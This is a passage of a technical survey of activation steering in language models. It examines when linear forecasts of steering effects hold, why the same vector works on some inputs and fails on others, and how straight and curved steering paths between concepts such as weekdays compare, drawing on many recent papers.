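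The true effect was about two to four times the linear forecast, close to the ratio that Hernandez and colleagues measured for their relation maps. The match may be a coincidence, since the two experiments measured different outputs, but the linear forecast was too low in both. Normalisation alone would make the forecast too high, so something else must make the slope at an ordinary hidden state small compared with the average slope along the path to another hidden state.

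### Useful strengths outside the linear range

If steering worked only where the response is proportional, the trust radius would be a good guide to choosing α. The post tests this on SAEBench-Unlearning, a benchmark in which a model must lose specific dangerous knowledge without falling below a required level of general capability. The standard method pushes along ten "forget" directions with one fixed strength. The post replaces this strength with the trust radius and tries several tolerances.

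The fixed strength did better at every tolerance. It removed the dangerous knowledge and kept general capability above the required level, while the radius-based version removed less knowledge and reduced capability below that level. The fixed strength was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next higher strengths on the benchmark, at 25 to 430 times the radius, also damaged capability too much. The useful range therefore had an upper limit, but it lay far outside the region where the linear forecast holds.

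In a second test, on steering a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, the radius-based strength looked better. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers, it beat the strongest fixed setting on both effect and coherence for 37 of 45 prompts. But the count fell to 29 when the steered model scored its own answers, and to 21 when a small Mistral model scored them. Because the comparison is with the strongest fixed setting rather than the best one, it mainly suggests that very strong steering worsens effect and coherence.

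Steering can therefore still work outside the linear range, but a slope measured at α = 0 no longer explains the result. Consistent with both experiments, the post recommends that papers report the trust radius at two tolerances alongside the steering strength they use.

### What larger strengths do to probabilities

Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a simplified model to show what happens over the whole range of steering strengths. The model stores one vector per context, and its output stage is entirely linear. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

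In this model, a difference-of-means vector changes the logit of each token z by αM(z), plus a constant shared by all tokens. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in the contexts with the target concept, minus its average in the contexts without it. Steering therefore multiplies each probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results to add up to one:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) exp(αM(z))

The slope of log p_α(z) with respect to α is M(z) minus the probability-weighted average of M over all tokens at that α. This average rises with α because steering shifts probability towards tokens with a high M. A token's probability therefore peaks when the average reaches its own M, and only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability.

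For example, take three tokens A, B and C with M = 2, 1 and 0:

| Strength α | A | B | C | Linear forecast for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 17% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 27% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | 0.4% | 49% |

B gains from steering at first and then loses almost everything to A, although all three logits are exactly linear in α.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower steering strengths than those of tokens in it. Steering therefore favours the concept over a range of strengths before a few tokens dominate. The combined probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. In real models, they estimated this probability by sampling 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and asking another language model whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly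 S-shaped, but for some layers and concepts, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

For small α, by contrast, the average loss increases by α²/2 times the average variance of M, with no linear term. The linear term vanishes because Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume perfect training, which means the unsteered model matches the data exactly and its average loss is at a minimum. The trust radius for the average loss is therefore zero, even though the loss on an individual input can have a steep slope. They conclude from the same assumption that steering always harms overall performance. Their experiments on eleven language models support this conclusion, because the average loss over a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around α = 0 in all of them.

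At very large strengths, the loss in real transformers stops rising. Later layers receive a normalised hidden state, so their outputs stay bounded while αv keeps growing. After the final normalisation, almost nothing remains except the direction of v, and the logits approach fixed values that do not depend on the prompt. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens under a vector for joy include "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". In the normalisation example, the same effect has begun by α = 3, where the component along the original state has shrunk to 32% of its original size.

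The theory leads to a different way of choosing α than the trust radius. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest strength at which the output doesn't degenerate, then searching below it for the strength that makes the concept most likely while keeping the increase in loss within a set limit. This requires tests at several strengths but doesn't assume a proportional response.

### Curvature in a few directions

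A steering vector has components along thousands of directions, and the output may be far more sensitive to some of them than to others. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, study this with the matrix of second derivatives of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of a token that signals the wanted behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They call the matrix the steering Hessian, and it splits into two parts:

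H = α² × the average over inputs of [JᵀSJ + Σⱼ rⱼ∇²zⱼ]

J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state. S contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and rⱼ is the first derivative with respect to logit zⱼ. The terms containing ∇²zⱼ come from the curvature of the later layers and would vanish if those layers were linear, but JᵀSJ would remain because it comes from the softmax.

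Azizi and colleagues state that JᵀSJ typically dominates. Where it does, strong curvature of the loss along a direction means that the logits are very sensitive to that direction, but not necessarily that they respond nonlinearly. The loss can therefore respond nonlinearly while the logits still respond linearly.

They estimated H for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on four behaviours at three layers each, for 36 conditions in total. The largest eigenvalue was between 50 and 3,727 times the smallest in absolute value. They approximated only 40 of about 4,000 eigenvalues, so these ratios are rough, but the curvature clearly differs greatly between directions. The 15 directions with the strongest curvature, which they call sharp, contained just 1 to 5% of the squared length of a difference-of-means vector.

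A part this small can still account for most of the curvature along the whole vector. Suppose 2% of the vector's squared length lies along directions with 1,000 times the curvature of the rest. These directions contribute 95% of the total curvature, and removing them would shorten the vector by 1% while reducing its curvature c by a factor of 21.

Azizi and colleagues report a smaller gain, with a median factor of 4 and a maximum of 12. This gain is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the largest that remains after removing the sharp directions. Both eigenvalues are upper limits on the curvature. A vector with at most 5% of its squared length in the sharp directions has a curvature well below the higher limit, so the ratio does not measure how much the curvature along the actual vector fell.

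The behavioural results are stronger. Subtracting the sharp part improved on the original vector in all 25 conditions in which the researchers generated longer texts, across three behaviours and three models. Steering along the sharp part alone favoured the wrong behaviour on 53 to 100% of inputs, depending on the condition. But this rate is the share of inputs on which the unwanted token is more likely than the wanted one under steering, so a model that already preferred the unwanted token would score high without any reversal. The researchers also report that the complete vector had the wrong sign at most layers for three of the four behaviours, so the sharp part may sometimes have pushed the same way as the rest.

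### Evidence that small steps are linear

A linear model of the later layers can be very accurate for small steps. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, treat GPT-2 as a dynamical system whose time steps are the layers and whose state is the last token's hidden state. They approximate each layer by its Jacobian around the hidden state a given prompt produces, then compress the result to 32 dimensions. The product of the compressed matrices predicts how much a perturbation at any layer will change the final hidden state along the concept's direction.

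To check the predictions, they push the hidden state of the full model by ε = 0.1 in both directions along a vector of length 1 and calculate

[y(ε) − y(−ε)]/(2ε)

The rank correlation across layers between predicted and measured effects, averaged over ten datasets, was about 0.77 in GPT-2, 0.81 in GPT-2-medium and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. The effects differed greatly between layers, and the most effective layer changed with the task, so the linear model captured more than a general trend. Agreement stayed high for ε from 0.01 to 0.5.

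This is good evidence that the Jacobian describes small steps well, but a weak test of proportionality. In the formula above, the quadratic term cancels because it is the same for ε and −ε. A correlation is also unaffected by overall scale, so predictions that underestimated every effect by a factor of three would still score 1. The steps are probably tiny, too. If the 1,280 coordinates of a hidden state in GPT-2-large had a typical size of 1, its length would be about 36, and a push of 0.1 would be about 0.3% of that.

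Nettasinghe and Joseph also use their linear model to divide a push among the layers with the least total energy, the sum of the squared strengths. In the full GPT-2-large, pushing every layer with the same strength often needed two to five times as much energy as this division for the same effect. Here too, the linear approximation is more useful for direction than for length, since it supplies only the proportions between the layers, and the overall strength comes from a search in the full model.

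The paper describes its linear model as deliberately local. The approximation improves with model size, which suggests that larger models need not be harder to approximate, but this result comes from three sizes of one old model family.

### An exact linear map for a single input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) reproduces a model's final vector from its input vectors by matrix multiplication, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The result holds for Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

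The method relies on each operation in these models having the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. Swish is sigmoid(x) times x, normalisation is one over the size of x, times x, and attention is a set of weights times a linear function of the token vectors. Golden runs the model on one prompt, freezes the sigmoids, sizes and attention weights at their values for that prompt, and computes the Jacobian of what remains. Multiplying this "detached Jacobian" by the input gives exactly the output.

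The exact match does not tell us how the output responds to a change. Take f(x) = x² and write it as A(x)x with A(x) = x. At x = 3, freezing A gives the linear map 3x, which correctly returns 9. At x = 3.1, the same map returns 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. The derivative at 3 is 6, not 3, and forecasts 9.6. In general, the product rule gives

change in A(x)x ≈ A(x)Δx + (change in A(x))x

and freezing A removes the last term. In a transformer, that term includes every shift of attention and every gate that opens or closes when we add a steering vector.

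The contrast between the detached and ordinary Jacobians is even sharper for normalisation. For a hidden state u of length 1, the detached Jacobian is the identity matrix, so it correctly returns u. But it also predicts that making u 10% longer will make the output 10% longer, when normalisation removes the change. The ordinary Jacobian maps u to zero, so it correctly predicts no change but cannot reproduce the output.

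Golden states that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input it was computed for, not at nearby inputs. Exactness at one point is also a weak condition, because infinitely many matrices map a given nonzero input vector to a given output vector. The reconstruction is useful for studying how a model arrived at one prediction, but it is not evidence that the model responds proportionally to steering.

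### Plateaus around natural hidden states

Linear forecasts often fall short of the true effect, possibly because a model's output does not change evenly as its hidden state moves. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moves the hidden state after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another, and measures how the output changes. The output hardly changes for much of the way, then changes sharply within a short distance. The borders between these stable regions become sharper with training and model size, and randomly initialised models have no such regions.

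The path between two prompts typically crosses only one such border, although hundreds or thousands of MLP gates change sign along it. The regions are therefore much larger than the zones in which all gates keep their signs. The effects of many small nonlinearities apparently offset one another for most of the path.

The outputs of later layers seem to counteract small disturbances, so they can partly cancel an added vector. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) perturbs the hidden state at layer 2 and measures the response at the second-to-last layer, because earlier work had found flatter plateaus in the response when more layers lay between the two points. It rotates the hidden state towards a chosen direction and keeps its length fixed, so a change in length can't cause the response. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026)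 reports that perturbed and artificial hidden states move towards the regions of natural ones as they pass through the layers.

The response depends on a perturbation's direction as well as its length. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment in which Gurnee replaced early hidden states with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder. This changed the next-token probabilities more than random vectors at the same distance from the original states did. The paper also cites Lindsey's finding that removing one dictionary vector's contribution to a hidden state affects performance much more than doubling it. Removing and doubling are steps of equal length in opposite directions, so the two effects would be equal in size if the response were proportional.

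On a plateau, the trust radius can be very short even though nothing dramatic happens at that distance. As an illustration, suppose that the output follows the curve

y = 1/(1 + exp(−4(α − 3)))

which is almost flat near α = 0 and rises steeply around α = 3. With a tolerance of 0.5, the trust radius is 0.20, because the slope at the start is tiny and the higher terms soon outgrow it. Yet at that strength y has changed by less than 0.00001. The large change comes at 15 times the radius, and no measurement of the first three derivatives at α = 0 would reliably locate it.

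This pattern would explain why attribution patching underestimates effects and why unlearning needed strengths far beyond the radius. The explanation is only plausible so far, because the plateau experiments mostly perturb the first few layers, while steering usually acts on middle layers, which leaves fewer layers to cancel the added vector.

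## Why does the same steering vector work on some inputs and fail on others?

A tangent vector belongs to one base point, but a steering vector is an average over many inputs, and researchers then add it to inputs outside that average. Its effect can differ between inputs even when the steering strength is small enough that each input's response is proportional to it.

### Wrong direction or low sensitivity

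Let y be a score for the wanted behaviour, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another, and let g(x) be the gradient of y with respect to the hidden state at h(x). To first order, adding αv changes the score by

α g(x)·v

Since v is the same for every input, its effect can vary only if the gradient does. The gradient may vary because the concept's direction differs between base points and the later layers respond to the local direction. If v = (1, 0) and an input's own displacement and gradient both equal (1, 0), the effect is α. If both equal (−0.5, 0.87) for another input, the effect is −0.5α, so v steers it the wrong way. Alternatively, the concept's direction may be the same everywhere, but the later layers may respond to it more strongly at some base points. If the gradient is (1, 0) for one input and (0.1, 0) for another, the same vector has a tenth of the effect on the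 second.

Steering each input with its own displacement D(x) distinguishes the two cases. The effect on the failing input rises from −0.5α to α in the first case but stays at 0.1α in the second. The one-day steps on the weekday circle are an extreme example of the first case, because each day has a displacement that works, but these displacements average to zero.

If the gradient were the same everywhere, a fixed vector would have the same effect on every input, no matter how curved the concept's layout was. Uneven steering alone is therefore not evidence that the layout is curved.

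### Averages that hide reversals

Suppose, for illustration, that a vector's effects across inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The vector works on average, but it has the opposite of the intended effect on 31% of inputs. Increasing α does not reduce this share as long as the effects stay proportional to α, because it multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. For the share to fall to 5%, the mean would have to be 1.64 standard deviations above zero.

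Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured such reversals on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. For each dataset they computed a difference-of-means vector and added it at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the logit of the wanted answer minus the logit of the other, plotted against steering strength. The slope of this line for a single input estimates g(x)·v.

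In both models tested, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, the slopes varied widely within each dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The slopes usually formed one broad peak in datasets where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one peak below zero.

Part of the explanation is that the wanted answer was sometimes option A and sometimes option B, and many vectors worked much better for one letter than for the other. Suppose a vector raises the wanted answer by 1 but also raises A relative to B by 2. Its effect is 3 when A is the wanted answer and −1 when B is. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation 2, as in the normal example, but half of the inputs move the wrong way. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, so balancing alone does not prevent this. The letter preference and a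 similar preference between "Yes" and "No" together explained much of the variance for some datasets, but most of it remained unexplained for others. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may not be linear in the model, or may be several behaviours under one name.

They also found that datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy in the other. But two models are a small sample, and the results of other methods vary a great deal between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods use a vector in place of examples in the prompt, as Nadaf's function vectors do. One adds the average output of selected attention heads, and the other replaces the hidden state with one from a prompt that contains examples. The researchers tried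 every layer, and for the first method also many strengths and numbers of heads, but many models still showed no improvement and some got worse.

The third method, DoLa, compares the final token probabilities with those an earlier layer would give and favours tokens whose probability has risen, without adding a vector. On a truthfulness test, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B, left it at 32% in Llama 3 8B, and lowered it from 44% to 39% in Qwen 2 72B. None of the three methods uses difference-of-means vectors, so these results do not contradict Tan and colleagues, but they do show that a method's success in one model family is weak evidence that it will work in another.

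### Do the individual displacements agree?

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. The higher the average cosine between a steering vector and the individual displacements behind it, the larger the effect and the fewer the reversals. Steering was also more reliable when the hidden states for the two answers overlapped less along the steering vector.

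*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of the same data, compares the lengths of the displacements with the length of the steering vector v. A typical displacement is about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, because much of each displacement cancels in the average. The component of the displacements along v averages exactly |v|. If they all have the same length L, their average cosine with v is therefore |v|/L, which is about 0.5 (an angle of 60°) for the best datasets and less than 0.25 (over 75°) for the worst. The share of the squared displacement that a constant vector explains is at most the square of this ratio, or about 25% in the best datasets and 6% in the worst.

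These numbers show that the displacement is not constant, but not why it varies. Braun attributes the variation to nonlinear representations of the behaviours, but differences between the answer letters could also produce some of it. Each displacement runs from the hidden state at one answer token to that at the other, so it includes a step from A to B or from B to A as well as the change in behaviour. If that step is perpendicular to the behaviour's direction and 1.7 times as long as the change in behaviour, the displacements are twice as long as their mean vector, even though the behaviour has the same direction for every input.

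Another of Braun's experiments casts doubt on whether agreement causes reliability. Adding an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour makes the training displacements agree much more closely. With some of these prompts, a vector computed from only ten pairs has a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full set on most datasets. Yet these vectors steer no more reliably than the others. The agreement may come largely from the instruction, which has the same wording in every pair. The new vectors may also have been at a disadvantage because the test questions had the same format as the original training prompts. Braun acknowledges that the link between agreement and reliability is only a correlation.

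### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

Can steering vary this much if every concept has one fixed direction? Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that it can, because concepts overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may need more concepts than that. They write the displacement from the current state to a fluent state that expresses the target concept as a sum over all n concepts:

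D = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

Each aᵢ is a fixed unit vector, and sᵢ is the amount by which concept i changes. The line along D is the axis of a cylinder around the input. Each term of the sum has a part along this axis and a part perpendicular to it. Gao and colleagues summarise the perpendicular parts with a plane containing the target concept's perpendicular part and the main perpendicular direction of the other concepts.

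A steering vector computed from many inputs rarely lies exactly along the axis for a new input, and its deviation points somewhere in this plane. In some sectors of the plane, the target concept outweighs the other concepts and appears early, but in other sectors they delay or suppress it. Because the axis and the sectors differ between inputs, the same vector can help one input and hinder another. Gao and colleagues conclude that D and v are enough to determine the size of the deviation but not whether it helps, because many combinations of s₁ to sₙ produce the same D when there are more concepts than dimensions.

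The hypothesis was tested on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. When the part of the steering vector perpendicular to an input's own displacement was shrunk, the concept appeared, and the text lost coherence, only at higher steering strengths. That fits the hypothesis, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, which would by itself have both effects.

In a second, more informative test, Gao and colleagues took pairs of inputs with the same target concept and compared the cosine between their displacements with the difference in the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. They found almost no correlation (−0.034). If steering failed only because displacements point in different directions, inputs with similar displacements should respond at similar strengths. The result suggests that the later layers' sensitivity also matters, although noise in the measured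 strengths could also hide a relationship. It does not conflict with Braun and colleagues' finding, which comes from comparing whole datasets rather than inputs within one concept.

Much of the cylinder's geometry holds regardless of how the model behaves. The perpendicular parts must cancel because their sum has to lie on the axis. Helpful and harmful sectors also follow from the first-order formula. A deviation u changes the score by g(x)·u, which is positive in one half of the plane and negative in the other unless the gradient is perpendicular to the plane. One of the formulas conflicts with the rest of the theory because it makes steerability proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between v and D and both exponents are positive. A vector along the axis would then have no effect, although Gao and colleagues describe that direction as ideal.

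A larger difficulty is that overlap between concept directions cannot by itself make a steering vector's effect depend on the input. If three concept directions lie 120° apart in a plane, a step along the first lowers the component along each of the others by half the step's length, whatever the starting hidden state. If the score were a linear function of the hidden state, the vector would change it by the same amount on every input. The variation has to come from the requirement that the target concept outweigh the others, which is a nonlinear response. The hypothesis thus keeps the representation linear and places the nonlinearity in how later layers use it.

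Some of the variation may also arise simply because inputs start at different values of w·h. If a concept appears once w·h passes a threshold, inputs that start further below the threshold need a larger α, even though v raises w·h equally for all of them. This would explain why steering takes effect later on some inputs as α increases, but not the reversed slopes that Tan and colleagues found.

The claim that outcomes are unpredictable applies only to predictions made from D and v alone. Anyone with access to the model can compute g(x) and use it to forecast the effect of a small step. Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework rather than a directly verifiable property of models.

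### Clusters or curves?

Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, give up the single direction instead. They start from optimal transport, which looks for the map that turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. Between two normal distributions with means m₁ and m₂, this map is

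T(h) = m₂ + A(h − m₁)

where the matrix A depends on the two covariances. Only if the covariances are equal does A become the identity and the map a translation by m₂ − m₁, the usual steering vector.

One paper argues that a real concept often has several clusters, such as different kinds of harmful request. Its method splits the hidden states of each class into K clusters and matches the source centres aᵢ with the target centres bⱼ. Each hidden state then moves by a weighted average of the differences bⱼ − aᵢ, with more weight on nearby source clusters.

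When displacements fall into clusters, steering with their average can reverse the intended effect on some inputs. Suppose 80% of inputs have the displacement (1, 0) and 20% have (−1, 1). The average is (0.6, 0.2), whose cosine is 0.95 with the first displacement and −0.45 with the second. If each group's gradient points along its own displacement, the average vector moves the second group, one input in five, the wrong way.

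*MAST* (2026) reports separate clusters with nearly perpendicular steering directions in a model that processes images and text, with the overall mean falling in the empty region between the clusters. The average of five perpendicular displacements of equal length is only 45% as long as each one, so averaging across such clusters could produce short steering vectors like those in Braun's data. However, *MAST* groups the data by label before clustering, which may account for some of the separation. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) finds that some prompt pairs give directions that differ from the rest, but excluding those pairs for one concept made steering worse in Gemma 3 27B. A pilot test favoured clustering for only 6 of 60 combinations of model and concept.

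The algorithm that Abdullaev and colleagues use, k-means, returns K clusters for any data, including points spread evenly along a smooth curve. A method that shifts each cluster separately can therefore work well because it approximates a curve in K pieces. The explanations do make different predictions about other measurements:

| Explanation | Displacement as the base point moves | Hidden states between groups | Changing an unrelated concept |
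|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Turns gradually | May fill the gap | Matters only if it moves the state along the curve |
| Clusters | Constant within a cluster, then jumps | Rare or absent | Matters only if it moves the state to another cluster |
| Overlap with a nonlinear response | Depends on the mix of concepts | No prediction | Can change the effect of v directly |

One could distinguish a curve from clusters by plotting the angle between two inputs' displacements against the distance between their base points. The angle should rise gradually along a curve and jump between clusters. This test needs a concept with many intermediate values, because seven weekdays would look like clusters either way. To test for overlap, one could hold the target concept fixed, change something else, such as the topic, and measure both D(x) and g(x)·v. If D(x) stays the same but the effect of v changes,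 neither a turning direction nor a change of cluster can explain the change. A concept may be both curved and clustered, and the later layers may also respond nonlinearly.

### Different vectors with similar effects

Braun's seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet their average effects were similar. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer a general reason why this can happen. To first order, steering changes the logits by αJ(x)v, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If some other vector v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0, then

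J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Any multiple of v₀ would also work, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect on that input.

In tests on five traits, including formality and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, adding a random vector perpendicular to v barely changed the trait scores that separate classifiers gave the generated text. The average difference was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, and effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. But these comparisons don't measure how far steering moved the scores from those of the unsteered model. If steering itself hardly moves a score, many different vectors will appear equivalent.

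The same problem affects the paper's most striking example, in which two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar scores in Llama. One of them is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the method doesn't determine whether it steers towards positive or negative sentiment.

Unlike the classifier scores, the logits change substantially when a perpendicular vector is added. If that vector satisfied J(x)v₀ = 0, adding it would leave the logits almost unchanged for small steps. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved the steered logits 85 to 105% as far as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this addition changes the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement is a longer step, because the difference between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is √2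 times as long as either. Length alone would give a ratio of 0.71, and the ratios for Qwen are 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the theory does, that vectors with different effects on the logits can receive similar trait scores.

Successful steering shows that v has a useful component along the gradient, but it leaves the rest of v undetermined, just as an accurate probe leaves most of a displacement undetermined. It therefore isn't enough to show that v is the model's own direction for a concept. If v is a difference of means, there is separate evidence that it represents the concept, because it is an average of real displacements. That evidence is only as strong as the agreement among those displacements, and successful steering does not strengthen it.

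Vectors with similar average effects can also affect individual inputs differently. The effects of Braun's seven kinds of vector correlate strongly across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual inputs are much more mixed, and some are negative. Two vectors are interchangeable on every input only if their difference v₀ satisfies J(x)v₀ = 0 for every x, and J(x) changes with x. Each input whose gradient is linearly independent of the previous ones rules out some of the alternatives to a vector v. In a 4,096-dimensional hidden space, knowing the first-order effects on a single score for 4,096 such inputs would rule out every vector except v. The dependence on the base point that makes steering unreliable could therefore help researchers distinguish between vectors, provided they compare the effects input by input.

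## What happens between two concepts when steering follows a straight line?

If a steering vector is the difference between two class means, raising its strength from 0 to 1 moves a hidden state from one mean to the other along a straight line. On the weekday circle, which has radius r, that line is a chord. The chord between neighbouring days stays close to the circle, with its midpoint 0.90r from the centre, but the midpoint between days three steps apart is only 0.22r from the centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) compares a model's outputs along such lines with its outputs along paths that curve through the concepts in between.

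### Two routes through the week

They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the hidden state at the last token in layer 28 of 32. Three similar tasks asked for months, letters and ages. For each task, they used PCA to reduce the hidden states to 64 dimensions, then averaged the states with the same correct answer to get one centroid per answer. The number of centroids ranged from 7 for weekdays to 91 for ages. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, through the centroids in order. The curve closes into a loop for weekdays and months.

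They built a second curve from the model's outputs. An output here is the list of probabilities for the possible answers, plus one entry for all other tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these lists for each answer, took the square root of every probability, and fitted another spline. The square roots turn ordinary distance into a multiple of the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions p and q:

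d(p, q) = |√p − √q|/√2

To steer from centroid a to centroid b, they let t run from 0 to 1 along one of two paths:

straight: (1 − t)a + tb

curved: s((1 − t)uₐ + tu_b)

Here s is the spline through the hidden states, and uₐ and u_b are the positions of the two centroids along it. For each of the 50 points on a path, they replace the hidden state in 16 different prompts with that point, run the remaining layers and average the resulting probabilities.

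On the straight path, probability jumps between answers that are not neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation", whereas on the curved path it passes through the answers in order. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes receive more probability than any single answer. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a companion post by the interpretability company Goodfire, the curved path from Monday to Friday runs through Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Going backwards through Sunday and Saturday would take one step fewer. Both routes around the loop follow the order of the days, so the endpoints alone don't determine what should come between them.

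### How far the outputs stray

To score a path, Wurgaft and colleagues measure how far each output lies from the nearest point of the output curve. They use the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less:

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum of this distance over the 50 points is the path's energy, and a low energy means that the outputs stay close to the curve. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap per point, where 100% is a perfect match:

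| Task | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95.3% | 87.0% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90.1% | 76.4% |

The straight path has 2.8 times the energy of the curved path on average, but for weekdays both paths stay close to the output curve at most points, which is consistent with a sudden jump. An output split evenly between two distant days is about 0.35 away from one that puts all its probability on either day, so three such points would more than account for the 0.93.

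The curved path has an advantage on this score because the output curve goes through the average output for every day, and the curved path goes through the matching average hidden states. The straight path goes through only two of them. A path of short straight pieces, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, would have the same advantage, and on the circle it would never be more than 10% of the radius away from the arc. Wurgaft and colleagues report no test of such a path, so their result supports going through the intermediate days, but not necessarily along a smooth curve.

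Straight steering also overwrites the whole hidden state, whereas curved steering overwrites only the 64 components and keeps the rest of the prompt's state. This should make little difference for weekdays and letters, because with 49 and 48 distinct prompts, the states vary in at most 48 dimensions, and 64 components can hold all of that variation. The ages task has 909 prompts, so the straight path may also erase information that the curved path keeps. Oozeer and colleagues make a fairer comparison by confining both paths to 64 components on the same four tasks. They still describe straight-line steering as either failing to move the model or producing incoherent intermediate states.

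### The destination and the subspace survive

Both paths end at the same concept, and nothing in these results suggests that the endpoint is wrong. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) provides separate evidence for the endpoint by showing that, in the later layers, moving a hidden state to the average state for an answer makes the model give that answer, while random moves of the same size rarely do. The path matters when someone stops partway, for example by using half the steering strength and hoping for half the effect.

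The results are also consistent with displacements lying in a subspace. A straight line between two points in a flat subspace stays in it, so the chord between two centroids lies in the same 64 dimensions as the spline. The subspace can contain every displacement between days and still include many points where the model gives no sensible answer.

The chord between distant days is also not close to a tangent, so we can infer little from its failure about short steps in the tangent direction. The failure does show that we can't divide a long displacement into equal parts and expect each part to move the concept by the same amount.

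The choice between a straight and a curved path should matter more when the curve bends more between the two endpoints. *PersonaManifold* (2026), a study of steering between personas, uses the ratio of the curved path's length to the straight path's length as an indicator. The two paths nearly coincide when this ratio is low, but when it is high, the straight path crosses regions where the researchers observed no personas. On the weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three steps apart.

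### Why would a straight path skip days?

A circle alone does not explain the jumps. On the flat weekday circle with the same linear read-out as before, each day's logit measures how far h lies from the centre in that day's direction. The chord from Monday to Thursday passes through the directions of Tuesday and Wednesday in turn, so each would have the highest logit for part of the way, although the model would become less certain near the centre.

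The days need to differ in some other way for the path to skip them. For example, let the circle have radius 1, and give each day an extra component of length s in a direction of its own, perpendicular to the circle and to the other days' directions. Let the read-out use these components too. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the logits are

Monday and Thursday: 0.05 + s²/2

Tuesday and Wednesday: 0.20

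If s is greater than 0.55, Monday has the highest logit until the midpoint and Thursday has it afterwards. The answer jumps from Monday to Thursday even though every logit changes linearly along the path. Seven centroids can spread over six dimensions, which leaves room for such components. The layout of the centroids alone can therefore produce the jumps, and only a few layers remain after layer 28 to add a nonlinear response.

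### Matching distances and optimised paths

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested whether the two curves have the same geometry. For pairs of points, they correlated the distance along the output curve with two distances between the corresponding hidden states, one along the hidden curve and one in a straight line. In a separate test, described below, they searched for hidden states that produce natural outputs and used R² to measure how closely these states follow the hidden curve.

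| Task | Correlation, distance along curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | R², optimised path | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
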